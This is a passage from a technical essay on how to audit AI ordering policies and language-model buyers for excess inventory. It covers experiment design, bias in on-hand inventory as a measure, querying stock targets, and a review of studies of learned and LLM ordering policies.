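Randomising by product assumes that one product's treatment doesn't affect another's stock. Shared storage breaks this assumption. Suppose the optimiser would hold 361 units of safety stock for each product, but the warehouse has room for only 340 of each. If the tester doubles the holding cost for half of the products, their safety stock falls to 287 units, which frees enough space for the others to rise to 361. The resulting difference of 74 units exaggerates the effect, because doubling the cost for every product would have reduced safety stock by only 53 units, from 340 to 287.

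One alternative is a switchback experiment, in which everything receives one treatment for a time and then the other. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) gives the example of a retailer that tests a promotion-planning algorithm by treating all its products as a single unit. The method suits promotions better than stock. *Experimentation with resource constraints* (Novak, Schmit and Spiegel, 2020) explains that the clothing retailer Stitch Fix rejected it because inventory took too long to settle after each switch, and by then the season might have changed. Short periods would understate the effect, since each treatment would begin with stock left over from the other.

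Stitch Fix instead divides its stock into "virtual warehouses". If there are 100 identical shirts and two treatments, each treatment can use only 50. However, smaller pools need proportionally more safety stock. If the lead times of the warehouse in the example didn't vary and its customers were split into two independent groups, total safety stock would rise from 148 units to about 209. Assigning each whole warehouse to one treatment avoids this, but few companies have enough similar warehouses for a precise comparison.

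### Suppliers and stockouts

Suppliers may react to the test. Andaz and colleagues found that, for some products, the share of an order expected to arrive fell as the order grew. A buyer that raised its target might therefore receive a smaller share of its order, which would give it a genuine reason to order still more. The tester should record the order quantity the policy generated, the rounded quantity the system sent to the supplier and the quantity that arrived.

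A tester also can't make real deliveries come early. Holding early goods in the yard until a fixed day makes lead times more regular but also longer, so the tester has to delay both groups to keep their averages equal. The tester could delay one group by exactly four days and the other by either zero or eight days with equal probability. Given the warehouse's usual lead times, both groups would then average 13 days, with a standard deviation of 2 days for the first and about 4.5 for the second. These delays would seldom put deliveries out of sequence for a product that the buyer orders every two weeks.

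Deliberate delays are expensive, particularly if the buyer doesn't respond. At the baseline, holding and shortages cost the warehouse about 452 a day. If the standard deviation of lead time doubled to 4 days, the daily cost would be about 846 with a prudent buyer and about 1,215 with a buyer that kept a fixed target of 1,261, mostly because of shortages. The size of the loss may also be uncertain, since *ORPR* reports that JD.com could not accurately measure stockouts or the resulting losses in its trial.

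Where a supplier offers more reliable deliveries, using them tests the same response with less risk to customers. A fictitious storage charge is also cheap. If the buyer's input shows a holding cost of 2 while the true cost is still 1, a prudent response raises the warehouse's real costs from about 452 to 483 a day, or 7 per cent.

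## Measuring the response and estimating what drives it

On-hand inventory is the easiest outcome to measure, because every stock system records it. But its average rises with risk even if the buyer's target stays the same, so an auditor who relies on it will conclude that the buyer is responding to risk when it isn't.

### Why on-hand inventory rises by itself

Suppose the standard deviation of the warehouse's lead time doubles from 2 days to 4 and the buyer leaves its target at 1,261 units. Average on-hand inventory still rises, from about 365 units to about 404, because stock on the shelves cannot fall below zero. Greater variation in lead-time demand therefore adds more stock when demand is low than it removes when demand is high.

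The size of the effect follows from a standard formula. Pauly (2025), in *Loss Functions for Inventory Control*, collects formulas for the average surplus and shortage under various demand distributions. They start from the fact that stock at the end of a lead time equals the inventory position at its start (stock on hand and on order, minus backorders) less the demand in between. Write m for expected lead-time demand, s for its standard deviation and u = (S − m)/s for the standardised target, which is the number of standard deviations by which the target S exceeds m. For normal demand, average on-hand inventory is

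I = (S − m) × Φ(u) + s × φ(u),

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u and φ(u) is the height of the bell curve there.

When s grows and S stays fixed, the s in front of φ(u) contributes φ(u) to the slope. A larger s also lowers u, which changes Φ(u) and φ(u), but these two effects cancel because S − m = s × u. The slope is therefore φ(u), which is always positive. In the warehouse it rises from 0.10 to 0.27 as s goes from 219 to 410, which produces the extra 38 units. The direction doesn't depend on assuming a bell curve, because no mean-preserving spread of lead-time demand can lower average on-hand inventory at a fixed target.

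| Buyer, as lead-time standard deviation doubles | Target | Average on-hand inventory | Average backorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent, h = 1 | 1,261 → 1,574 | 365 → 683 | 5 → 9 |
| Fixed target, h = 1 | 1,261 → 1,261 | 365 → 404 | 5 → 43 |
| Prudent, h = 38 | 806 → 723 | 48 → 90 | 143 → 267 |

In the last row, a prudent buyer with a very high holding cost lowers its target, but its on-hand inventory still rises. Inventory rises in all three rows, so the sign of the change does not show what the buyer did.

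Changes in holding cost don't have this problem, because they don't affect demand or deliveries. But on-hand inventory is still a noisy measure of the optimiser's response. Its daily level has a standard deviation of about 210 units, while doubling the holding cost should lower its average by only 68. An auditor would need about 150 independent snapshots at each holding cost to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. Snapshots taken less than a lead time apart aren't independent, so collecting enough would take more than three and a half years at each holding cost.

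If the auditor has only stock records, subtracting average backorders from average on-hand inventory removes the bias. The result equals the target minus expected lead-time demand. For the fixed buyer, this difference is about 361 units both before and after the change.

### What company inventories can show

This bias also affects the evidence from real companies. Roumiantsev and Netessine used the inventories that companies reported at the end of each quarter, and they acknowledge that end-of-period stock should rise with demand uncertainty whatever the costs. They argue that these inventories still move in the predicted direction. That is true for companies that optimise, but inventories would move in the same direction at companies that never adjusted their targets.

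Their main regression explains the logarithm of each company's inventory. It includes a separate constant for each company, plus terms for seasons and a time trend. The coefficients show how much inventory changes when each factor rises by 1 per cent:

| Factor | How the study measured it | Change in inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of business | Cost of goods sold | +0.68% |
| Lead time | Days of unpaid supplier bills | +0.11% |
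| Shortage cost | Gross margin | +0.03% |
| Demand uncertainty | Variation in sales over four quarters, after removing trend and season | +0.02% |
| Holding cost | Interest rate on three-month Treasury bills | +0.03%, not statistically significant |

In the warehouse, a 1 per cent rise in the standard deviation of daily demand would raise average on-hand inventory by about 0.17 per cent with a prudent buyer and about 0.01 per cent with a fixed target. The companies' 0.02 per cent is too ambiguous to count for or against prudence. It looks closer to the fixed target, but company inventories also include raw materials and cycle stock, and a crude measure of uncertainty pulls the estimate towards zero.

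The measure of lead time rises with what a company owes its suppliers, so buying a lot of stock can raise both inventory and measured lead time even if deliveries are no slower. Roumiantsev and Netessine accept that the measure may partly reflect payment terms. They don't measure how variable lead times are, which is the risk that matters most in the warehouse.

Holding cost is the weakest of the five. The Treasury bill rate, used to measure it, leaves out physical storage and is the same for every company in a given quarter. The regression can therefore estimate its effect only from changes over time, when much else in the economy was also changing. The estimated effect had the predicted negative sign in only three of eight industries (oil and gas, wholesale, and food). When the researchers removed the time trend, the effect became negative and significant in most tests. Using a company-specific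 cost of capital instead gave much the same results. Because the estimate depends on whether the regression includes a time trend, it can't establish whether companies respond to holding cost.

### Recovering the target by querying the policy

An auditor with access to the policy can measure the target directly by varying only the inventory position, holding the demand history, delivery records and costs constant, and recording the order each time. A buyer with a target of 1,261 should order 261 units at a position of 1,000, 161 at 1,100, 61 at 1,200 and nothing at 1,300. The order plus the position gives the target, and the sum should be the same at every position where the buyer orders anything. Where the buyer orders nothing, the auditor learns only that the target is no higher than the position.

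Maggiar and colleagues probed their policy in this way, in a setting where goods arrive at once, and took the order at zero stock as the target. Doing the same in the warehouse is risky because a position of zero would mean empty shelves and nothing on the way, which a buyer that normally keeps its position near 1,261 would almost never have seen in training. Maggiar and colleagues saw problems with orders in rarely visited states when they added lead times. Positions between about 1,000 and 1,250 are safer to probe.

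The auditor should also move 100 units from the shelves to the list of goods on order, leaving the total unchanged. If customers wait when stock runs out, the optimiser's order should stay the same.

Orders that don't fall one for one with stock can have several causes, each with its own remedy:

- If the system rounds orders to packs of 50, the order plus the position moves up and down by as much as 50 units. Querying every position across one full pack and averaging removes the variation. If the system always rounds up, the average will also be about 25 units too high.
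- If the buyer orders in fixed batches, the order is the same at every position below the reorder point. The auditor should find the position at which ordering starts and add the batch size, which gives the order-up-to level.
- If orders stop growing at low positions, the buyer has probably reached a limit on order size. Queries closer to the target avoid the limit.
- If the buyer closes only part of the gap, the order at zero stock understates the target. A buyer that orders half the gap to 1,261 each day would order about 630 units at zero. The auditor can extend the line to the position where orders reach zero, which is still 1,261. In daily operation, though, this buyer's position after ordering would average only about 1,161, so both figures belong in the results.

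Lost sales are harder to deal with. Maggiar and colleagues cite research in which only about 17 per cent of customers would delay a purchase when an item was out of stock. If the rest go elsewhere and deliveries take time, the best policy has no single target, and its order depends on when the goods already on order will arrive. The auditor can then query the optimiser at a fixed set of realistic stock positions under each condition and compare the average orders, or run it in a simulator and average the inventory position just after each order. Either method gives a usable measure of the response, but the prediction has to come from a benchmark policy in the same simulator because the newsvendor formula no longer applies exactly.

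### From targets to causes

Once the auditor has a target for each combination of risk and holding cost, two plots can separate most of the models of over-accumulation. The procedure is:

1. Subtract expected lead-time demand from each target to get safety stock.
2. For each holding cost, plot safety stock against the standard deviation of lead-time demand and fit a straight line. The intercept estimates any fixed surplus, and the slope estimates z.
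3. Convert each z into the implied critical ratio, c = Φ(z).
4. Plot (1 − c)/c against the holding cost, h, and fit another line.

The quantity in the last step, (1 − c)/c, is useful because it changes linearly with h. For a prudent buyer, c = p/(p + h), so (1 − c)/c = h/p. This is a line through the origin with slope 1/p, which is 1/19, or about 0.053, in the warehouse. If a buyer places a value λ on each unit held, then (1 − c)/c = (h − λ)/p. The slope is the same, but the intercept is −λ/p and the line crosses the horizontal axis at h = λ. If the buyer counts only a fraction w of the holding cost, the slope becomes w/p. If it multiplies the shortage cost by k, the slope becomes 1/(kp).

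Suppose an auditor tests an unknown buyer in the warehouse and finds these targets:

| Standard deviation of lead time | Standard deviation of lead-time demand | Target, h = 1 | Target, h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 219 | 1,387 | 1,279 |
| 4 days | 410 | 1,759 | 1,556 |

The buyer's target moves in the expected direction in every test. It rises with risk, falls with holding cost and responds less to risk when holding cost is higher. At h = 1, safety stock rises from 487 to 859 units as the standard deviation rises by 191, a slope of about 1.95. Extending this line to a standard deviation of zero gives an intercept of about 60 units. At h = 2, the slope is about 1.45 and the intercept is again about 60, so the buyer carries a fixed surplus of about that size.

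The two slopes imply critical ratios (c) of 0.974 and 0.927, so (1 − c)/c is about 0.026 at h = 1 and 0.079 at h = 2. The line through those points has a slope of 0.053, or about 1/19, which matches the true shortage cost of 19. It crosses the horizontal axis at h = 0.5. The buyer therefore weighs shortages correctly but also values each unit in stock at 0.5 a day. A test at h = 0.5 would be a simple check, because the buyer should then fill the warehouse to its 3,000-unit limit.

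The order of the steps matters. If the auditor went straight to the second plot without removing a fixed surplus, the surplus would distort the implied ratios. The next table gives the values of (1 − c)/c for the models whose baseline safety stock is 507 units, alongside the prudent buyer:

| Model | h = 0.5 | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent buyer | 0.026 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
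| Value on stock, λ = 0.8 | At capacity | 0.011 | 0.063 | 0.958 |
| Shortage cost exaggerated fivefold, or holding cost counted at a fifth | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.200 |
| Fixed surplus of 146 units, not removed | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.338 |

When h is between 0.5 and 2, a surplus that hasn't been removed is hard to tell from a misweighted cost. A cell where the buyer has reached capacity doesn't belong in the fitted line, because it shows only that the buyer sees no net cost in holding more.

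The slope of the second plot reveals a misweighted cost only if the auditor knows the true p from another source. Otherwise, a slope of 1/95 could mean either that the buyer exaggerates a shortage cost of 19 or that shortages cost 95. The auditor can interpret the intercept without knowing p.

### Mistakes about the standard deviation

Both plots depend heavily on the standard deviation of lead-time demand. Suppose the auditor estimates it at 191 units, 13 per cent too low, while the buyer correctly uses 219. The prudent safety stock of 361 then looks like 1.89 standard deviations instead of 1.645, and the implied shortage cost is about 33 instead of 19. If the auditor's estimate were 13 per cent too high, the implied cost would be about 13.

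The error can also make a prudent buyer appear to value stock for its own sake. With the figure of 191, the line through the points for h = 1 and h = 2 crosses the horizontal axis at about 0.26. The same thing happens if the auditor has the right figure and the buyer overestimates the risk. The mistake shows up in the expensive cell, where h is 19. A prudent buyer holds no safety stock there whatever standard deviation it assumes, so its point stays at 1.0, while the line through the other two points predicts about 0.76.

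Deliveries that overtake one another cause a larger error. *Analysis and management of periodic review, order-up-to level inventory systems* points out that models that ignore overtaking overestimate the standard deviation of the lead times that matter for stock. In the version of the warehouse with independent lead times, the prudent safety stock was about 140 units when the lead-time standard deviation was 2 days and 131 when it was 4. An auditor who plotted these against the usual figures of 219 and 410 would get an almost flat line with an intercept of about 150 units, and would wrongly conclude that a prudent buyer was holding a fixed surplus.

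When lead-time demand isn't normal, even a prudent buyer's points may not lie on a straight line. The auditor can instead compute the exact prudent safety stock for each cell and put that on the horizontal axis. A prudent buyer's points then lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 1, whatever the distribution.

### Inferring a hospital's costs from its decisions

Olivares and colleagues used the same transformation to estimate how a hospital weighed idle operating rooms against overruns when it reserved time for heart surgery.

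The researchers first estimated a distribution of durations for each operation from features such as the type of procedure, the surgeon and the number of arteries bypassed. They then calculated F(Q), the probability that the operation would finish within the reserved time Q, and converted it to 1/F(Q) − 1. This ratio equals (1 − c)/c, the cost of a minute of idle time relative to a minute of overrun. Finally, they regressed the ratio on the features of each case.

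The median ratio was 1.79, or 1.56 in a second version of the model that attributed unexplained differences to random mistakes instead of unobserved costs. A rough calculation gives a similar ratio. About 63 per cent of operations overran, so about 37 per cent finished in time, and 1/0.37 − 1 is 1.7. On average, the hospital reserved 338 minutes for operations that took 367.

The variation between cases is harder to interpret. Other things being equal, operations that combined several procedures had an implied ratio almost six times as high as the rest. Idle time may really be more expensive in complicated cases, which use resources in heavy demand, or staff may underestimate how long those cases take. Olivares and colleagues built one model in which only the forecasting bias varied and another in which only the costs varied, and a statistical comparison could not reject either.

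The researchers could have separated bias from cost more easily if some operations had been more predictable than others, but they found no significant evidence of this. An auditor of an AI buyer can create differences in predictability by changing the variability of lead times, as the first plot requires.

Olivares and colleagues also adjusted the standard errors in the second step to allow for uncertainty in the first. An auditor should do the same, for instance by repeating the whole calculation on many resampled sets of runs. Otherwise the implied costs will look much more precise than they are.

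### A benchmark with the same information

A buyer that learns about risk from recent history can only estimate the true standard deviation. With n independent observations from a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√(2(n − 1)) of the true value. For 32 observations, that is about 13 per cent.

Suppose the warehouse's buyer estimates everything from 32 days of demand and 32 independent deliveries, then applies the prudent formula perfectly. Errors in the two standard deviations make its target vary by about 39 units from one history to another. Errors in average demand make it vary by about 48 units, and errors in average lead time by about 35. The combined variation, the square root of the summed squares, is about 71 units. That is almost as large as the 74-unit response to a doubled holding cost, so a single target of 1,330 would be weak evidence of excess.

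Comparing the buyer with 1,261 would count all of this as the buyer's error. Maggiar and colleagues use a fairer benchmark alongside the full-information one. It fits a gamma distribution to the average and standard deviation of the same 32 demands the policy receives, then orders up to the critical quantile. An auditor can calculate such a benchmark for every history and study the gap between its target and the buyer's. If an unusually busy month raised both targets by 60 units, the gap would be unchanged.

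Even this benchmark is slightly too low for a careful buyer, because it is calculated as if the estimates were exact. For normally distributed demand in a single period, a buyer that allowed for the uncertainty of estimating from 32 observations would hold about 1.72 estimated standard deviations of cover rather than 1.645. With only 8 observations, it would hold about 2.01. This extra stock is precautionary, and it shrinks as the demand history grows.

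If the auditor estimates the standard deviations on the first plot's horizontal axis from a different sample than the one the buyer saw, random errors flatten the line and raise its intercept, which again looks like a fixed surplus. In a simulation, the auditor can avoid this by using the true standard deviations and averaging the buyer's targets over many histories.

### When to call a response flat

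A result that isn't statistically significant does not show that the buyer failed to respond. Suppose doubling the holding cost lowers the target by 10 units on average, with a standard error of 35. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 79 to a rise of 59. It includes both no response and the full prudent response, a fall of 74, so the test can't distinguish between them.

An equivalence test assumes that the response is not flat unless the data show otherwise. The auditor decides in advance how small a response would count as flat. A reasonable margin is a quarter of the prudent response, or about 18 units for a doubled holding cost. The auditor calls the response flat only if the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −18 and +18, which keeps the risk of wrongly calling it flat at or below 5 per cent. If the average fall were still 10 units but the standard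 error were 4, the interval would run from about −17 to −3. The response would then be flat for practical purposes, even though it differs significantly from zero.

The margin should depend on the intervention. A quarter of the prudent response is 78 units when lead-time variability doubles. When the standard deviation of demand halves, the target should move by only 24 units, and few tests could resolve a quarter of that, which is 6 units.

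Showing that a response is flat takes far more data than detecting a prudent one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d between two conditions, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v/d)²

histories per condition, where v is the standard deviation of targets between histories. With v at 71 and d at 74, n is about 15, or 16 after a correction for small samples. For an equivalence test with margin g, when the true response is zero, the corresponding formula is

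n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × (v/g)².

n rises to about 255 with a margin of 18.4 units. That value would apply to a buyer that keeps a fixed service level, following its demand history but ignoring holding cost. A buyer that orders up to the same figure every time has no variation between histories, so a handful of runs would be enough.

Using the same histories under both holding costs sharply reduces the number of histories needed, because most of the variation cancels. The factor of 2 also drops out of the formula, and v becomes the standard deviation of the change in target on a single history. If that standard deviation were 20 units in a pilot run, about 12 histories would be enough to show that the response is flat. Changes in risk require different histories, but the auditor can still reduce the variation by matching busy days with busy days and subtracting the benchmark's target from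 the buyer's.

These numbers are counts of histories for one frozen policy. To learn what an objective tends to produce, an auditor would have to treat each training run as one observation, even if they queried the resulting policy a thousand times. If targets varied by 40 units between training runs, the auditor would need about 6 runs at each holding cost to detect the prudent response and about 80 to show that there was none.

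## What learned ordering policies have shown

Researchers usually judge a learned ordering policy by its profit. Profit is an imprecise measure of hedging because it hardly changes when a stock target is slightly wrong. The orders are more informative, and Maggiar and colleagues examined them for several classic inventory problems.

### Learning to hedge from 32 past demands

In the simplest problem, goods arrive immediately and customers who find the shelf empty go elsewhere. The 40,000 simulated training products differ in prices, costs and demand. The policy's inputs are a product's prices and costs, its current stock and its last 32 demands.

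The researchers then compared it with two benchmarks on 100,000 new products. One benchmark is given each product's true demand distribution and orders up to the exact critical quantile. It earned 4,567.58 per period on average, and the learned policy earned 4,548.95, or 0.41 per cent less. The other benchmark fits a gamma distribution to the same 32 demands. It also earned 4,548.95, so the learned policy did as well as a method that had the same data and the right rule built in.

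The 0.41 per cent shortfall looks smaller than it is because most of the reward is profit margin that any sensible policy would earn. The simulated products have an average margin of 50 and average demand of 100, so a policy with perfect foresight would earn about 5,000 per period. Holding and shortages therefore cost the best policy roughly 430 per period and the learned policy about 19 more, an increase of over 4 per cent. In the warehouse, a target that was typically wrong by about 60 units would cause an increase of that size. That error is not much smaller than the 74-unit response to a doubled holding cost, so a near-optimal reward doesn't prove that a policy responds correctly to each parameter.

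The learned policy does worse when demand is more variable. Maggiar and colleagues write that the gap to the optimal policy decreases as the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rises, but they record performance shortfalls as negative gaps, so a decreasing gap means a larger shortfall. They also describe performance falling as demand becomes more volatile. An auditor should therefore expect the least accurate targets in the test cells with the most variable demand. More training products and longer demand histories both improved the results.

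### Why comparing products is weaker than changing one product

When the researchers varied the starting stock of three products, orders fell almost exactly one for one as stock rose. A prudent buyer would order this way, but so would a buyer that always fills its capacity. With a limit of 1,407 units, the second buyer orders 407 units when it has 1,000 and 307 when it has 1,100. The pattern therefore shows that a policy has a stock target, but not whether that target is prudent. Policies trained on as few as three products already showed this pattern, even though their targets were poor.

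The targets are better evidence. For 1,000 randomly chosen products, they were close to the optimal ones, with larger errors where demand was more variable. But products differ greatly in how much they sell, and any reasonable rule sets higher targets for products that sell more. A policy that always ordered up to 1.8 times average demand would ignore variability completely. Under a normal approximation, its targets would still have a correlation of about 0.94 with the optimal ones if every product had a critical ratio of 0.95, and average demand and its variability differed between products as they do in the simulated data.

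An auditor can avoid this problem by changing one product's parameters. A product with the warehouse's costs and daily demand but instant delivery has a prudent target of about 149 units. If the auditor doubles only the holding cost in the policy's input, the target should fall to about 139. To test the response to variability, the auditor can move each of the 32 past demands halfway towards their average, which should lower the target to about 125.

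The auditor can also calculate the slope of the order with respect to the holding cost directly, because neural network training software computes such slopes automatically. Maggiar and colleagues used slopes to correct their policies, but only slopes with respect to stock.

### Lead times, spoilage and returns

With lead times of two to seven periods, the learned policies earned more than two standard rules that were given the true demand distribution. Their advantage over the better rule grew from 0.29 per cent at two periods to 3.79 per cent at seven. Each policy faced a fixed lead time, so the experiments did not test hedging against erratic deliveries, which are the larger risk in the warehouse.

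When customers don't wait for out-of-stock items, the newsvendor target is an upper limit on how far a buyer should raise its stock on hand and on order. A learned policy that matched that target exactly could therefore be overstocked, which matters when choosing a benchmark.

The experiments with perishable goods come closer to testing cost sensitivity, because unsold stock becomes more expensive when it spoils. With a shelf life of two periods, a rule that ignored spoilage earned 3,392 per period and the learned policy earned 4,177. The best fixed targets the researchers could find for each product earned 4,208. Training evidently adjusted the policy for spoilage, but the rewards don't show how much this lowered the stock.

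In another experiment, the policy could also return goods to the supplier for a refund no greater than the purchase price. The best policy in this setting uses two stock levels. It orders when stock is below the lower level, returns goods when stock is above the upper level, and does nothing in between. The learned policy reproduced this pattern, although large surpluses occurred only at the start of each training run.

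A buyer above its target orders nothing, whatever its reasons for holding stock, so returns could help an auditor tell those reasons apart. Suppose the warehouse paid 15 for each unit and could return it for 10, so that returning a unit and rebuying it later would lose 5. With a holding cost of 1 a day, and ignoring uncertainty, a prudent buyer would return any unit it didn't expect to sell within five days. A buyer that valued each unit in stock at 0.8 a day would have a net holding cost of 0.2 a day, so it would keep units for up to 25 days.

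A buyer that counted only a fifth of the holding cost would keep stock for 25 days, while one that exaggerated the shortage cost fivefold would return it after five. The two errors lead to identical stock targets, but returns can distinguish them as long as the buyer weighs the purchase price and the refund correctly.

### Runaway buying without a reward for stock

Some of the learned policies with lead times ordered more when they had more stock, which a prudent buyer would never do. This happened mainly at stock levels that were rare or absent in training. To prevent it, Maggiar and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective. The penalty applies when an extra unit of stock raises the order, or lowers it by more than one unit. It also applies when an order responds more strongly to older stock than to units ordered more recently.

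They tested the penalty on weekly sales from Corporación Favorita, an Ecuadorian retailer. The training data covered 26 weeks with no Christmas, and the test data included several Christmases and the 2016 earthquake. At each of several training-set sizes, the researchers trained 200 policies with the penalty and 200 without it.

One policy trained on 1,000 products without the penalty already carried more stock than its penalised counterpart. When the earthquake caused a jump in demand, the unpenalised policy went into a loop of ever larger purchases and higher inventory. The two policies had made very similar decisions at ordinary stock levels. At much higher levels, the unpenalised policy's orders were essentially noise, so it could keep buying even when it had far too much stock.

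At this training size, the typical policy performed well. The median reward was about 2,198 without the penalty and 2,200 with it. But without the penalty, a few failures were so expensive that they lowered the average reward to about −735,000. With 10,000 training products, the average without the penalty was 2,232, close to the median.

This is the clearest case of an AI buyer accumulating stock regardless of need, and nothing in its reward favoured holding stock. An auditor who queried it only near its usual target would have missed the fault, so a test should also include stock levels several times higher, where the order should be zero. The penalty would still allow some kinds of excess, such as a fixed surplus of 146 units, because its conditions concern how orders respond to stock, not how they respond to holding cost or variability.

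Learned policies do not always carry more stock than conventional ones. In a separate test on the Favorita data with instant deliveries, the learned policy consistently set lower targets than a system that forecast demand and then calculated an order. Over 156 weeks it earned 0.85 per cent more and avoided stockouts almost as often (85.4 per cent of the time, against 85.7 per cent).

### Policies trained for one set of costs

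Earlier researchers usually trained a separate policy for each set of costs and demand conditions. Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues (2018) did this in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?*, using the A3C algorithm for problems with lost sales, two suppliers or several levels of warehouses.

A policy of this kind is trained on only one holding cost, so an auditor can test its response to a different one only by retraining it, which can take a lot of processor time. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) cites about 24 hours of processor time for each configuration of A3C and about 250 configurations for each problem. That comes to about 6,000 hours for one set of conditions, or about 72,000 for the twelve main cells of the warehouse test.

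For some problems with lost sales, where customers don't wait for stock, the A3C policies also alternated between two order sizes, which an auditor could mistake for insensitivity to need. In such problems, ordering a constant amount whatever the current stock becomes close to optimal when lead times are very long, because today's stock is a poor guide to what the warehouse will need when the order arrives.

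Such a buyer should still respond to costs by changing the size of its regular order. If the warehouse's customers went elsewhere when it ran out and each lost sale cost 19, the best constant order would be about 95 units a day with a holding cost of 1 and 93 with a holding cost of 2, according to an approximation from queueing theory. The higher holding cost would reduce average stock on the shelves from about 92 units to 65.

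### Policies trained across many conditions

In *Zero-shot Generalization in Inventory Management*, Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues (2024) trained one policy for a wide range of demand patterns, lead times and costs. "Zero-shot" means the policy can handle new conditions without retraining. Unlike the policy of Maggiar and colleagues, it receives the demand and lead-time distributions as inputs. In use, a separate statistical step estimates these distributions from recent data, allowing for demand that went unrecorded during stockouts. Temizöz and colleagues report that the policy consistently outperformed two standard rules when all three were given the true parameters.

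The separation lets an auditor distinguish a buyer that overestimates risk from one that responds badly to a correct estimate. The auditor can give the policy the true distributions, double the variability of lead times and see how its orders change. If the orders are prudent with the true distributions but excessive in normal use, the estimates are at fault. The auditor can't separate the two steps as easily in a policy that sees only past demands.

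Temizöz and colleagues have published their code and the trained policy, so an outside auditor could run such a test. Neither they nor Maggiar and colleagues changed variability and holding cost in this way to look for accumulation.

### A readable rule written by a language model

Baek asked language models to write ordering algorithms rather than place each order themselves. The prompt described a lost-sales problem with fixed lead times and gave broad ranges for its parameters. The strongest model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, took about ten minutes to return a program, which Baek then ran on 19 settings. On average, the program's costs were 1.27 per cent below those of the best existing method Baek compared it with in each setting.

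The program starts with the stock on the shelves and projects it forward to just before the new order arrives. In each period it subtracts expected demand, allows for the fact that stock can't fall below zero, and adds any delivery that is due. The order is then

order = T − m − a × √v,

rounded to a whole number and kept between zero and the largest permitted order. T is a stock target, and m and v are the mean and variance of the projected stock. The coefficient a determines how the order responds to uncertainty. The program chooses T and a for each setting by simulating many combinations and keeping the cheapest.

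An auditor can read some of the comparative statics from this formula. If a is negative, the order rises when projected stock becomes less certain. For example, with T at 100, m at 60 and a at −0.3, the order is 43 units when the standard deviation of projected stock is 10 and 46 when it is 20. With a neural network, the auditor would have to query the model repeatedly to learn the same thing.

When a is zero, the formula becomes an existing rule called projected inventory-level control. Baek refitted both versions in all 19 settings and compared them on the same simulated demand. The best value of a was negative every time, although the search also allowed positive values. The extra term lowered cost in every setting, by 0.447 per cent on average. The extra stock cost less than the shortages it prevented, so it was precautionary in the strict sense. The saving is probably small because T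 already covers the usual level of uncertainty, and the extra term only adjusts for changes from one order to the next.

The formula doesn't give the full response to a change in conditions, because the values of T and a also change. The auditor has to run the program under the old and new conditions and compare the resulting orders. Baek's settings allow only part of this comparison, because demand follows a Poisson distribution. Its variance equals its mean, so demand can't become more variable while its average stays the same.

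The holding cost is 1 in every setting, but the shortage cost varies. The two costs affect the best orders only through their ratio, so reducing the shortage cost from 19 to 9.5 would change those orders in the same way as doubling the holding cost. Baek's settings include shortage costs of 19 and 9 with the same demand and lead time, so comparing the program's orders in those two settings would closely approximate the warehouse's holding-cost test.

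## What language-model buyers have shown

Most studies of language models as buyers start from a finding about people. In Schweitzer and Cachon's newsvendor experiment, people ordered about 177 units on average when a unit cost 3 francs and the best order was 225, and about 134 when it cost 9 francs and the best order was 75. Their average order fell by only 29 per cent as much as it should have, and both averages lay between the best order and mean demand of about 150. Many later experiments have found the same pattern, known as the pull to the centre. Researchers usually attribute it to people anchoring on mean demand and adjusting too little.

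### A large change in cost and a small response

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave the same problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B. Each model placed orders for 15 rounds and received the demand and its profit after each round. The researchers ran every condition ten times with different demand sequences. They were looking for human biases, but comparing the orders at the two unit costs also provides a simple comparative-statics test.

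| Buyer | Order when a unit costs 3 | Order when a unit costs 9 | Share of the required change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 100% |
| People | 177 | 134 | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 5% |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −7% |

This change in cost was much larger than any in the warehouse test. It tripled the loss on an unsold unit, from 3 francs to 9, and cut the profit lost on a missing unit from 9 francs to 3, so the critical ratio fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A tester who changed only the holding cost would have to multiply it by nine to get the same fall. Because both costs changed, the experiment can't isolate the response to holding cost. The models are also old, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024.

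The experiment's design may explain some of the weak response to cost. Each run used both unit costs in turn, and Liu and colleagues found that the first cost influenced a model's later orders. Their adjustment scores for each sequence can be used to compare the first halves of the runs alone. In those halves, GPT-4o ordered about 180 units at the low cost and 158 at the high one, a difference of 15 per cent of the required change. For GPT-4, the difference was still only about 6 per cent of the required change.

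The models also responded weakly to the change in cost when demand followed a bell curve. The best order fell from 184 to 117, but GPT-4's order fell only from 181 to 176 and GPT-4o's from 170 to 158, while LLaMA-8B's stayed at 154. With right-skewed demand, GPT-4o came close to the best orders at both costs. It may have been lucky, because the prompt gave only the mean and range of that demand, and the model couldn't have calculated the best order without the standard deviation.

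### Why this is anchoring and not accumulation

GPT-4 ordered 175 units at the high unit cost, when 75 would have been best, but ordered 43 too few at the low unit cost. GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B also ordered too few at the low unit cost, by 49 and 77 units. GPT-4's excess at the high cost looks like hoarding, but a buyer that adds a fixed surplus, values stock for its own sake, exaggerates shortages or gives too little weight to holding cost never orders less than a prudent buyer. A buyer that fills its capacity would have ordered far more, since the prompt set no limit.

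In the warehouse, where the critical ratio is 0.95, an anchored buyer would hold too little stock. If it started from expected lead-time demand of 900 units and made 5 per cent of the prudent adjustment, its target would be about 918 units instead of 1,261. Doubling the holding cost would lower the 918-unit target by only about 4 units.

Anchoring on mean demand doesn't fully explain the orders, though. The best orders at the two costs average 150 units, the same as demand, so a symmetrical pull towards the mean would leave the average at 150. People's orders averaged 155 and LLaMA-8B's 153, but GPT-4o's averaged 172 and GPT-4's 179. Liu and colleagues describe the orders as clustering around mean demand and don't account for the GPT models' extra 20 to 30 units.

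### More variable demand around the same average

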